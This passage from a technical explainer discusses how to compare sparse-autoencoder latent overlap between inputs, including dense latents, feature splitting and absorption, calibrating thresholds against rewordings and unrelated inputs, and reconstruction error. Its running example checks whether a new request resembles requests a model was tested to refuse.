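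Both options discard information if dense latents represent something real, and researchers have disagreed about whether they do. Gao and colleagues often found pairs with nearly opposite directions among the ten densest latents of their GPT-2 SAEs. They suspected a training failure in which one latent of the pair cancels spurious activations of the other. Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents are only a product of training. They took the activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions that the dense latents span, and trained a new SAE on the rest. It learned almost no dense latents. When they removed the directions of an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents appeared as before. This is good evidence that something in the model's activations produces dense latents, although Sun and colleagues allow that some dense latents may be noisy mixtures of sparse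 features.

They interpret each opposite pair as two latents that together represent one line, one for each end. The latents in a pair are not independent, but this doesn't change the expected counts. If the 20 dense latents in the example formed ten pairs, with exactly one member of each pair firing on each token, two unrelated tokens would agree on half the pairs on average. The expected number of shared latents would still be 5, and the expected union 15.

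Some dense latents track things that an analyst may want to ignore. In GPT-2 small, the two densest latents that Gao and colleagues found fire on about 40% and 35% of tokens. One fires more strongly late in the text and the other near the beginning. Sun and colleagues found latents that track the distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence, and others that distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words. Two prompts of similar length may share position latents even if their topics differ.

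Other dense latents are harder to justify excluding. Sun and colleagues found a pair whose activation closely follows the model's uncertainty about the next token. At layer 25, near the end of the network, about a fifth of the dense latents raise or lower the probability of many tokens that start with the same letter. In the refusal case, a latent that favors tokens starting with "I" could help distinguish a reply that opens with "I can't" from one that opens with "Sure". Removing all dense latents from a late layer may therefore remove some evidence about the reply.

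Dense latents in the middle layers are also a problem because the same latent can stand for different things in different texts. One pair of opposite latents at layer 12 seemed to separate facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from press conferences in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations toward one end of the pair or the other and had a language model judge which end the resulting text matched. The judge could not decide in 4% of cases when it saw examples from the same document, compared with 71% when the examples came from elsewhere. Two inputs could therefore share a latent from this pair without sharing a topic. Keeping that latent in the score would add a false match, but removing it would discard part of what the model represents about each input.

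Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense latents they found, so nobody knows everything that removing them discards. The safest approach is to compute the score with and without them, treating them the same way in both baselines. If the conclusion changes between the two scores, it depends on latents that few people understand.

### Whether active sets behave like lists of features

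Rewordings would be easy to calibrate if an active set worked like a list of the features present in the input. Adding a detail would then add latents without removing any. Bolik and colleagues first tested this idea on artificial data, training ReLU SAEs on activation vectors built as sums of known feature directions. They then presented two features separately and together. They call an SAE union-consistent if the active set for the pair equals the union of the two separate sets.

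With 10 to 100 features in a 50-dimensional space, the Jaccard index between the actual and expected sets was mostly between 0.8 and 1. The narrowest SAEs did worst, usually because they lost expected latents rather than adding new ones. In a 1,000-dimensional space with up to 5,000 features, agreement was poor for narrow SAEs and rose sharply as their width approached the number of features. Bolik and colleagues also took feature directions from a real SAE for Gemma 3 270M. Wide SAEs again scored high, but so did some very narrow ones, perhaps because many different inputs activated the same few latents. A dictionary too small to distinguish the inputs can therefore also produce a high overlap, and only a baseline from unrelated inputs would reveal this.

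They then took 30,000 snippets of up to 100 characters from The Pile, a large collection of natural text, and looked for groups with similar active sets. Pooling over whole snippets would have produced very large sets, so they compared tokens instead. For each token in one snippet, they found the token in the other snippet that shared the most latents with it, then averaged the numbers of shared latents over both directions. Snippets that shared at least 25 latents by this measure often formed coherent groups, such as news about political conferences, mathematics exercises, and politicians talking about Donald Trump.

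One group contained encyclopedia entries listing the possible meanings of a name. All of them include the phrase "may refer to", but the strongest matches were on the names themselves, which differed in every entry. The latents apparently responded to the role of the name in the text. This is encouraging for the method, though the evidence consists of examples that people found meaningful, and users of the browsing tool choose the cut-off by eye. Several groups also reflect the type of text as much as its subject. In the refusal case, a film script might match other film scripts more closely than it matches plain requests for the same recipe.

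Bolik and colleagues made a more formal comparison with human word categories. They placed each word in the sentence "This is a …", recorded the latents active on the word, and grouped the words by Jaccard overlap. They scored the groups by adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the human categories and about 0 for chance agreement. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best layer reached 0.43 with cosine similarity on the raw activations but only 0.30 with overlap. In Gemma 3 270M, cosine similarity reached 0.47 and overlap reached 0.46 with the best of six SAEs. Overlap scored slightly higher in the three largest Gemma models, but taking the best of six SAEs gave it an advantage over the single raw score.

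For Gemma 3 27B, the best layer's score ranged from 0.27 to 0.44 across the six SAEs, so a threshold that works for one SAE may fail for another, even on the same model.

The SAE can't be the main reason for the near-zero correlation with human typicality rankings, in which a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, because raw activations also did poorly. Two inputs that a person finds very similar may be far apart in the model, so the threshold should come from measured scores, not just from reading a few pairs and deciding which look similar.

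### How much a small change can remove

The adjective experiment gives the clearest picture of how far an active set can shift when an input barely changes. Bolik and colleagues wrote 200 sequences with up to five adjectives each and placed every version in the same short sentence. If A_0 is the noun's active set without adjectives and A_k its active set after k adjectives, the share of lost latents is

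    R = |A_0 \ A_k| / |A_0|

R, the share of the noun's latents lost when adjectives are added, is one minus the reverse containment. When the two sets of latents are the same size, the Jaccard index equals (1 − R)/(1 + R), so the typical losses of 20% to 60% correspond to scores between 0.67 and 0.25. In the deeper layers, a single adjective removed around half of the noun's latents, which would give a score of 0.33. The first adjective usually had the largest effect, and all five together removed roughly 20 percentage points more than one did.

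To check whether the lost latents had been active earlier in the network, Bolik and colleagues applied the SAE from the layer where the loss occurred to the activations of all earlier layers. For losses in the middle layers of the Gemma models and GPT-2 small, typically 50% to 80% of the lost latents had been active earlier. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share was about 40% at all depths. For most Gemma SAEs, these latents had usually been active on the noun and not just elsewhere in the phrase. However, a latent lost in a deeper layer has more earlier layers in which it could have fired, and the check leaves many lost latents unexplained.

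Next, they looked at the latents' values before the activation function sets most of them to zero. A strongly negative value would suggest that the adjective had pushed the activation away from the latent's direction, while a value near zero would suggest that the latent had merely faded. In the Gemma model they examined most closely, about 80% of the lost latents that had been active earlier were near zero on the noun. For JumpReLU SAEs, "near zero" means within one threshold of zero on either side, so it includes latents that only just failed to fire. In Mistral-7B, almost all had clearly negative values, and GPT-2 small showed no clear pattern. Latents that had never been active earlier did not fit either description well. The same drop in overlap can therefore reflect small or large changes in the underlying values, and the analyst should check those values before concluding that a latent's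 content is gone.

One possible cause is interference. Latent directions are not exactly at right angles, so adding new content can lower the value of an unrelated latent. Bolik and colleagues simulated this by adding up to 2,000 randomly chosen latent directions to the noun's activation vector, scaling their sum to be as large as the vector itself. In some early and middle layers of the Gemma models, this removed about as many latents as real adjectives do. But real losses tend to grow with depth, and the simulated ones did not follow that trend. The simulation also gave very different results in Gemma than in GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, although real adjectives removed similar shares of latents in all of these models. Bolik and colleagues conclude that interference may contribute to the losses but cannot fully explain them.

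It is similarly doubtful that absorption, in which a specific latent takes over the content of a general one, explains the lost latents. The Gemma SAEs were trained with a method designed to reduce absorption, yet they lost latents at much the same rate as the others. This comparison is only suggestive, because the other SAEs belong to different models. Automatic descriptions fit the lost latents less well than the surviving ones, but the difference was small compared with the variation within each group.

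An adjective adds information, so these losses do not directly measure the effect of pure rewording, and Bolik and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to paraphrases. However, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) found that replacing just one word with a synonym lowered top-k overlap by roughly 30%.

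### Setting a threshold from the two baselines

The analyst should fix the SAE, layer, token position, activation cut-off, pooling rule and score before seeing how the new input scores, then collect unrelated inputs that match the new one in language, format and length. Karne, for example, matched unrelated sentences in length to within three words. In the refusal case, harmless requests for film dialogue are good candidates, because a threshold based only on cake recipes would not show how much of the overlap comes from the film format.

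The analyst scores each of these inputs against the same 400 tested requests, using the same rule as for the new request. The film-script request had 51 of its 60 latents in the pool. This is no evidence of a special similarity to the refused requests if harmless film requests typically have 50 of 60, but it is much more interesting if they typically have 20.

For the second baseline, the analyst rewords a sample of the tested requests and scores each rewording in the same way. Someone has to check that the meaning is unchanged. Karne had a language model write paraphrases, removed poor ones with an automatic similarity measure, and asked native speakers whether the rest kept the meaning and read naturally. The speakers accepted 96% of the English paraphrases without correction but only 71% of the Serbian ones. If users will change the format of their requests, the rewordings should include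 such changes too, since Mei and Ma found that wrappers and added context change latents more than small edits do.

The analyst now has two distributions of scores and can take a threshold from each. The first threshold is a low percentile of the scores for harmless rewordings, such as the 5th, which nearly all of them reach. The second is a high percentile of the scores for unrelated inputs, such as the 99th, which few of them exceed. The table shows two invented cases with normally distributed scores.

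| | Baselines far apart | Baselines overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated inputs, mean and standard deviation | 0.12 ± 0.04 | 0.30 ± 0.10 |
| Rewordings, mean and standard deviation | 0.60 ± 0.12 | 0.50 ± 0.12 |
| 99th percentile of unrelated inputs | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| 5th percentile of rewordings | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Share of rewordings above the 99th percentile of unrelated inputs | over 99% | 39% |

When the baselines are far apart, a new input that scores above 0.40 is about as close to the tested set as a rewording would be. One that scores below 0.21 can't be told apart from unrelated text. An input that scores 0.35 has something in common with the tested requests, but it changes the active set more than nearly all rewordings do. A change this large may be normal for a new request of the same kind. To find out, the analyst can remove each tested request in turn and score it against the other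 399.

Estimating the 99th percentile takes many unrelated inputs. With 1,000 of them, only ten scores lie above it, and with 100 it depends almost entirely on the highest one or two. Comparing 100 unrelated inputs with 400 tested requests gives 40,000 pair scores, but these aren't independent because they reuse the same 100 inputs, so it is better to estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole inputs rather than pairs. In routine use, a 1% error rate would also let through about 100 of every 10,000 unrelated inputs.

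When the baselines overlap, no single threshold separates the two groups. In the second case, a threshold of 0.53 would exclude most harmless rewordings, while one of 0.30 would let through about half of the unrelated inputs. Scores above 0.53 are still good evidence of similarity, and scores below 0.30 are evidence that the input is more than a rewording. Scores between the two are weak evidence either way. A score of 0.45, for example, is only about 2.4 times as likely for a rewording as for an unrelated input. If one in ten incoming requests were a rewording and the rest were unrelated, only about one in five requests with that score would be rewordings.

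The analyst can try to separate the baselines by changing the settings, perhaps by using a single token instead of a pool or by removing dense latents. The analyst should choose the new settings on one set of baseline inputs and confirm them on another, because with enough attempts some setting will separate any small sample. If the baselines still overlap and the new request falls between the thresholds, the comparison is inconclusive. The evaluators should treat the request as untested and run it through the model to see whether the model refuses.

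## When one feature is spread over several latents

An overlap score counts latents, so it depends on how finely the dictionary divides what the model represents. When one feature is spread over several latents, two inputs that share the feature can activate different latents and so look different. Two inputs can also look more alike than they are if one broad latent covers things that the model distinguishes. A calibrated threshold doesn't remove these errors, because they affect some features much more than others.

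### Splitting in a narrow and a wide dictionary

Splitting means that several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent in a smaller one. Suppose latent 40 in the earlier six-latent example is a general latent for illegal drugs. The tested input asks about heroin and the new input about methamphetamine, so latent 40 fires on both. A wider dictionary, trained on the same activations, replaces latent 40 with a latent for opioids (40a) and one for stimulants (40b), while everything else stays the same.

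| | Narrow dictionary | Wide dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Drug latent active on the tested input | 40 | 40a |
| Drug latent active on the new input | 40 | 40b |
| Contribution to the shared latents | 1 | 0 |
| Contribution to the union | 1 | 2 |
| Jaccard index of the two inputs | 3/6 = 0.50 | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| Containment | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2/4 = 0.50 |

The model's activations are identical in both columns. If the other two shared latents split the same way, the Jaccard index would be 0/9.

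How much this lowers an average score depends on the number of narrower latents and how common each one is. If every drug request activates exactly one of them, and latent j fires on a share r_j of drug requests, two random drug requests activate the same one with probability

    Σ r_j²

For two equally common latents this is 1/2, and for ten it is 1/10. Weighting latents by rarity makes the problem worse, because each narrow latent is rarer than the general one and so gets a larger weight.

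Splitting affects pooled containment much less. Suppose 100 of the 400 refused requests concern drugs, and a narrow latent fires on 5% of drug requests. The chance that the pool lacks this latent is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Splitting may therefore explain why a new request has high pooled containment but a low score against its nearest tested input, although an unusual combination of familiar latents would produce the same pattern.

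In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a simple case in an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B, where one latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". They don't consider this a problem for interpretation, since both latents are easy to identify. But an overlap score wouldn't count the first letter that "latter" and "LIFT" share.

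### Latents that are too coarse

A narrow dictionary might have a single latent for drugs of every kind, which fires on both a question about ibuprofen doses and the methamphetamine request. This shared latent raises the overlap score, although the model may represent the two substances quite differently and refuse only one of the requests. Some very narrow dictionaries produced high overlap in Bolik and colleagues' tests on artificial data, and this is one way that can happen.

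A coarse latent can arise simply because the dictionary has too few latents to go round. The sparsity penalty can also favor one. *HiPACE* (2026) compares the costs for an idealized set of related features, such as several kinds of fruit. Suppose k of them are active at once, and each differs from their common direction by a component of length α. If every active latent costs λ, then k separate latents cost kλ and leave no error, while one shared latent costs λ and leaves a squared error of kα². The shared latent is cheaper when λ is above

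    λ_c = α² k / (k − 1)

With α = 0.5, this threshold is 0.5 for two active features and about 0.28 for ten. Training is therefore more likely to merge features when they are similar and when many of them occur together. If only one of them is active at a time, a separate latent costs no more than a shared one, and the penalty gives no reason to merge them. (*HiPACE* calls the merged outcome "absorption", a term that more often refers to the different problem described below.)

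Whether a latent is too coarse depends on what the analyst wants to know. The narrow dictionary in the table gives the more useful score if the model refuses requests about opioids and stimulants for the same reason, but the wide dictionary's score is more useful if the model's safety training covered only opioids.

### Why no single width is right

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give reasons to doubt that any width between these extremes avoids both errors. They took eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents each, and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, which they call stitching. This needs no retraining, because a latent from another SAE just adds its own term to the output.

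Sometimes the extra latent improves the reconstruction because it carries information the smaller dictionary lacked. Leask and colleagues call such latents novel. In other cases the reconstruction gets worse because the smaller dictionary already represents the same content, and the stitched SAE now adds it twice. The larger dictionary's latents can then replace their counterparts in the smaller one. Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues treated a latent as novel if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with that of every latent in the smaller dictionary.

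By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary were novel compared with the smallest. One fires on "make sure", and its cosine similarity to its closest counterparts is only about 0.3. When this latent is active, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error rises by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE. A wider dictionary therefore adds new content as well as finer divisions, so when the overlap changes with width, an analyst can't attribute all of the change to splitting.

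Some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in the smaller ones, which suggests that these larger-dictionary latents combine features. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with objects that come in three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary can represent them with six latents, one for each color and each shape, and activate two per object. A larger one can have nine latents, one for each combination, and activate only one per object. A blue square and a blue circle together activate three latents in the small dictionary and share the one for blue, but they share none in the large dictionary. A wide dictionary might likewise have a latent for drug deals in film dialogue, which would not match the latents for plain drug requests or for other film scenes.

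To test whether latents can be broken down into parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a first one. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 units, of which about four were active for each latent. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into units for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of a latent's units, a language model picked the matching latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so its units are far from a complete account of each latent.

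Leask and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder's width should depend on the task, but they don't provide a way to find the best one. For an overlap test, a reasonable choice is the width that best separates rewordings from unrelated inputs.

### Absorption and the sparsity penalty

With splitting, the analyst can read the labels and notice that "opioids" and "stimulants" are related. Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent seems to work, but it fails to fire on certain inputs where a more specific latent fires and carries the general latent's content.

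The word "short" starts with S, so an SAE with one latent for "starts with S" and another for "short" would need both to represent it. The SAE can reduce the sparsity penalty by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent and leaving the general latent off.

Chanin and colleagues prove that this lowers the loss. Let f_1 be the direction of the general feature and f_2 that of the specific one, at right angles and both of length 1, and assume that the specific feature never occurs without the general one. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption in the encoder directions e and decoder directions d:

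    e_1 = f_1 − δ f_2        d_1 = f_1
    e_2 = f_2                d_2 = f_2 + δ f_1

If only the general feature is present, latent 1 has a value of 1 and latent 2 is off. If both features are present, latent 1 has a value of 1 − δ and latent 2 has a value of 1, so the output is

    (1 − δ) f_1 + (f_2 + δ f_1) = f_1 + f_2

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ. But if both features occur together with probability p_11 and the general one occurs alone with probability p_10, the average total activation is

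    p_11 (2 − δ) + p_10

The loss is lowest at δ = 1, where the general latent is off whenever the specific feature is present. The proof lets d_2 grow longer as δ rises, which exaggerates the reduction. If all decoder directions have length 1, the total activation for an input with both features falls from 2 to about 1.41 rather than to 1, which still lowers the loss.

Chanin and colleagues also trained a small SAE on artificial activations with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they fired independently. But when one feature could fire only alongside a second, more general feature, the latent for the general feature stopped firing exactly when both features were present. The latents for the other two features remained correct.

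Absorption was often partial when the strength of the general feature varied. In one example, the general latent had a value of 1.00 when its feature occurred alone and 0.22 when the specific feature was also present. When the general feature was a quarter weaker, the latent switched off. Partial absorption also appeared when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. An activation cut-off above zero can therefore turn partial absorption into a complete mismatch.

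In the refusal case, suppose a tested request asks about illegal drugs in general and activates only the general drug latent, while the new request mentions methamphetamine. Without absorption, the new request would activate both the general latent and a "methamphetamine" latent, so the two requests would share one of two drug latents. If the methamphetamine latent absorbs the general one, the new request activates only the methamphetamine latent and the requests share no drug latents. The score drops even though the model represents both requests as being about drugs.

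### The first-letter experiments

To measure absorption in real models, researchers need a feature whose presence they can check on every input. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a token. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that listed a few words with their first letters and ended with a new word, and recorded the activations at that word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe (a linear classifier that reads the activations directly) and looked for the closest SAE latent. They used the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

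No SAE's latents matched the probes. SAEs with few active latents per token tended to have first-letter latents that were usually right when they fired but missed many words. In SAEs with many active latents per token, the first-letter latents missed fewer words but fired wrongly more often.

One latent at layer 3 looks like a clear "starts with S" feature, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fires on most words that start with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. The "short" latent has a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the general latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. Switching off the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but had no significant effect once Chanin and colleagues had removed the S direction from it. This is strong evidence that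 the "short" latent carried the first-letter information the model used.

Counting such cases requires separating them from ordinary splits like the two "L" latents. Chanin and colleagues used k-sparse probing, which selects the k latents that together best identify a letter and trains a probe on those alone. They increased k from 1 to 15 and counted an additional latent as part of a split if adding it raised the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03. Going from one latent to two clearly raised the score for "L" but hardly changed it for "N".

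They then looked for words on which all the selected latents were off but the ordinary probe still identified the letter. For each of these words, they estimated how much every active latent contributed to the model's choice of the correct letter over the others. They counted a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect had a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeded the next largest by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is

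    absorption cases / words the ordinary probe classifies correctly

Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, the rate was higher when the dictionary was wider or fewer latents were active per token. It showed no clear pattern across layers. An analyst who moves to a wider dictionary to avoid coarse latents may therefore get more absorption as well as more splitting.

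The measure probably underestimates the problem, because it misses cases where several latents absorb the feature together and cases where the general latent still fires weakly. It also does not work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information to a later token. It is less certain how far the rates apply to concepts such as harm. A word's first letter never changes, but a chemical's name can appear in a harmful request or a safety leaflet, so the link between the specific and the general feature is looser for harm.

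### How often latents miss matching texts

Absorption is only one reason why a latent may fail to fire. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured these failures regardless of cause. For each latent, they collected 15 short texts on which it fires and had a language model write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires. The language model never saw a description of the latent, so a poor description could not affect the result.

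The first experiment used an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about a million latents. Of the latents examined, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test. Even among these, 82 (about 6%) fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 fired on at most a fifth.

When new texts fail to activate their latent, the cause is mostly the latent rather than a lack of similarity in the texts. Tian and colleagues mixed 62 texts that had failed to activate their latent with real examples and unrelated texts, and had people rate them without knowing which was which. The raters judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the latent's own examples, compared with 83% of the real examples. They rated only one failed text as unrelated.

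Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. It also fell as width increased in all seven types of SAE that Tian and colleagues compared on smaller dictionaries. At a fixed width, SAEs with more active latents were more sensitive.

A rough calculation shows what this means for overlap. Suppose two texts match on every feature, and each relevant latent fires on each text independently with probability s. By the same reasoning as for chance overlap, the Jaccard index is close to

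    s / (2 − s)

For s = 0.93 this is 0.87, and for s = 0.86 it is 0.75, so even a perfect match would score lower with the wider dictionary. These figures are only indicative, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare latents and latents that did not fire reliably on shortened versions of their own examples. These exclusions removed 79% of the latents at the largest width.

### When the number of active latents is wrong

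Whoever trains an SAE chooses its L0, the average number of latents active on a token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) show in *Sparse but Wrong* that the wrong L0 can make single latents represent mixtures of features. They created artificial activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained SAEs with an L0 of 5, 11 or 18. With an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the true features. With 18, it mixed some features but still learned many correctly. With 5, the mixing affected every latent.

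An SAE with too few active latents can't represent every feature on a token, so it reconstructs better if each latent also includes parts of features that tend to occur with its main feature. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features at the same L0, so an analyst can't use reconstruction error to spot the problem. A latent can also include a negative component of a feature that rarely occurs with its main feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of Harry Potter.

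Both kinds of mixing can distort an overlap score if they also affect the encoder. A "methamphetamine" latent with a positive chemistry component could fire on a harmless chemistry question and create a false match. If the same latent had a negative screenplay component, the film-script frame could keep it from firing and hide a real match.

The correct L0 for a real model is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose averaging the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions, since latents that contain parts of the same features point in more similar directions. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the correct L0. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it began to rise sharply when L0 fell below about 200, which was also where sparse probes worked best. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents. The measure can have a broad minimum, so it is better at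 ruling out values that are clearly too low than at finding the best one. It also requires several SAEs with different settings, so an analyst with a single public SAE can't use it to find the correct L0.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest check is to repeat the comparison with dictionaries of several widths. Each dictionary has its own baselines, so instead of raw scores the analyst should compare where the new input falls between the rewordings and the unrelated inputs. If it stays close to the rewordings at every width, the result does not depend much on how finely the dictionary divides features. If it drops toward the unrelated inputs in the wide dictionary, the analyst can inspect the latents that stopped matching to see whether they are narrow versions of the same feature. This multiplies the work, and the analyst should decide in advance how to combine the results.

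The analyst can also link latents whose decoder directions have a cosine above some cut-off, then count groups of linked latents instead of individual latents. If this puts 40a and 40b in one group, the Jaccard index in the example returns to 0.50. But a low cut-off merges features that the model distinguishes, and a chain of links can join two latents that have little in common. The cut-off also depends on the SAE. Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma Scope when they matched latents across widths. Grouping by direction is also unlikely to fix absorption, because an absorbing latent may contain only a small component of the general direction, as the "short" latent does.

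Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe a pattern they call feature sharding, which this kind of grouping does address. In an SAE for the small model Pythia-160M, two latents have similar decoder directions (cosine 0.74), but one fires on "the" and the other mostly in possessive contexts. They fired on 316 and 57 tokens, with only 7 in common. Yet adding one direction to the model's activations changed its output in nearly the same way as adding the other. Zhang and Wang found that 21.5% of latent pairs with similar directions fire at largely separate positions.

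Grouping latents that often fire together would miss such pairs. It would also fail to group latents 40a and 40b if they never fire on the same token, or a general latent with a specific one if the general latent stays off whenever the specific one fires. A better method is to run a narrow SAE on the same text and assign each wide latent to the narrow latent most often active alongside it. Latents 40a and 40b would then both go to latent 40. This requires a second SAE and a large sample of text, and any coarse latent in the narrow SAE will produce a coarse group.

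Some newer SAEs build the levels into training. A Matryoshka SAE arranges its latents in nested sets, named after the Russian dolls, and has to reconstruct the activation from each set separately. Apart from an extra term that discourages dead latents, its loss is

    L = Σ_m (‖h − ĥ_m‖² + λ S_m)

Here ĥ_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents, S_m is their sparsity penalty, and the sum runs over several values of m. The smallest set has no room for a "short" latent, so the reconstruction would be worse if its "starts with S" latent stayed off on that word. This discourages absorption. The analyst can also use a single SAE to compute overlap separately for each set, from general latents to specific ones.

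*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) compared several architectures on artificial data with 16,384 known features, about two-thirds of them arranged in hierarchies. Matryoshka SAEs detected the true features best, with an average F1 score of up to about 0.88, but they reconstructed the activations poorly and, with few active latents, had many dead ones. The F1 score counts every kind of missed or false firing, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from reduced absorption. Matryoshka SAEs were also among the types that became less sensitive as width increased in Tian and colleagues' tests.

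Earlier methods look for general latents that are active whenever a specific one is, but absorption breaks this pattern. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) adds a condition on how the two latents contribute to the reconstruction. Cao and colleagues report that Tree SAEs learn pairs of general and specific latents much better than existing SAEs and remain competitive on several benchmarks. Learning more pairs would help an analyst group latents, but it doesn't measure how often the general latent still fails to fire.

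If the comparison depends on one or two known concepts, the analyst can train a linear probe for each instead of using a dictionary. In the artificial data, such probes had an average F1 score of 0.974 on the most frequent features, well above that of the best SAE. But the analyst needs labeled examples for every concept, and a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. Probes also detect only the concepts the analyst chose to test, so they would not have revealed the unexpected screenplay latent.

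The two methods work well together. In the refusal case, the analyst could train a probe for illegal drugs on varied requests and apply it to both the tested requests and the film script. If the probe detects drugs in the film script but the general drug latent is inactive, absorption or splitting is a likely cause. The analyst should not then count the inactive latent as a difference in content. A k-sparse probe can identify which latents carry the concept, so the analyst can count them as one.

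## What the dictionary leaves out

Two inputs can activate the same latents at the same strengths and still have different activation vectors. The whole difference then lies in the reconstruction error, e, which is the part of the activation vector missing from the SAE's output:

    h = ĥ + e

The later layers of the model receive h, which includes the reconstruction error e. An overlap score depends only on the latents, which determine ĥ but not e. With splitting or absorption, some latent still carries the feature and an analyst can look for it, but if the feature is in e, no latent carries it.

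Suppose activation vectors have three entries, and the dictionary has one latent for the first entry, one for the second and none for the third. Suppose also that the model refuses a request when 0.1 times the first entry, plus 0.1 times the second, plus the third, is above zero.

| | Tested input | New input |
|---|---|---|
| Activation vector h | (4, 2, 1) | (4, 2, −1) |
| Latent activations | 4 and 2 | 4 and 2 |
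| Reconstruction ĥ | (4, 2, 0) | (4, 2, 0) |
| Reconstruction error e | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, −1) |
| Refusal value computed from h | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| Refusal value computed from ĥ | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The Jaccard index, containment and weighted Jaccard index are all 1, yet the model refuses only the tested input. The SAE's reconstruction error makes up only 1/21, or about 5%, of each activation vector's squared length. The cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0.90, so comparing them directly, without the SAE, would have shown a difference.

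### How the error divides

The usual measure of what an SAE leaves out is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

    FVU = E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here E is the average over a large sample of tokens, and h̄ is the mean activation vector. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an SAE that always output the mean would have an FVU of 1. Researchers often report the variance explained, which is one minus the FVU. Templeton and colleagues reported at least 65% for the three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, so the reconstructions missed up to 35% of the variance.

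Some of the missing variance comes from features for which the dictionary has no latent. If such a feature has its own direction, its contribution to h is roughly a linear function of h, and so is the error it causes. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, used this idea to divide the error. They fitted the linear map B that best predicts e from h, and called the remainder nonlinear error:

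    e = B h + e_nonlinear

They fitted the map on 150,000 activation vectors from Gemma 2 or Llama 3.1 and tested it on another 97,000. It predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE, and often about half. The error's squared length was even easier to predict, with a linear function of h explaining 70% to 95% of its variation.

In the middle layers, the linear part of the error shrinks as dictionaries grow, while the nonlinear part stays about the same size if the number of active latents doesn't change. Suppose a narrow SAE leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, half of it linear. A wider one might leave 20%, with the linear part down to 5% because it has latents for features the narrow one missed, and the nonlinear part still at 15%. In other layers the nonlinear part also seemed to fall somewhat with width, though there were too few SAEs to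 be sure.

Engels and colleagues doubt that the nonlinear part of SAE error consists mainly of features that SAEs have yet to learn. When they trained new SAEs on each part separately, the one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret. They also tried a slower method that searches for a good combination of latent activations on each token. It lowered the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

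Leaving out either part raised the model's prediction loss roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the nonlinear part isn't just noise that the model ignores. Larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. If one dictionary reconstructs the film-script request poorly, a wider one probably will too, so an analyst can't count on extra width to fix the problem.

### Why a high fidelity figure is not enough

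*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside one dominant direction unexplained. An analyst who saw only the first figure might dismiss the SAEs' error.

The dominant direction comes from massive activations, extremely large values that occur in a few entries of the activation vector on certain tokens. They can place nearly all of the variance along a single line, the first principal component. If w is that line's share of the variance, the total divides as

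    FVU_total = w FVU_line + (1 − w) FVU_rest

The SAEs reconstructed the line almost perfectly, so FVU_line was close to zero and

    FVU_rest / FVU_total ≈ 1 / (1 − w)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 99.89%, so the headline figure understates the error in all other directions by a factor of about 890. The table gives results for five of the models. Its last column is the increase in cross-entropy loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation. Cross-entropy loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token.

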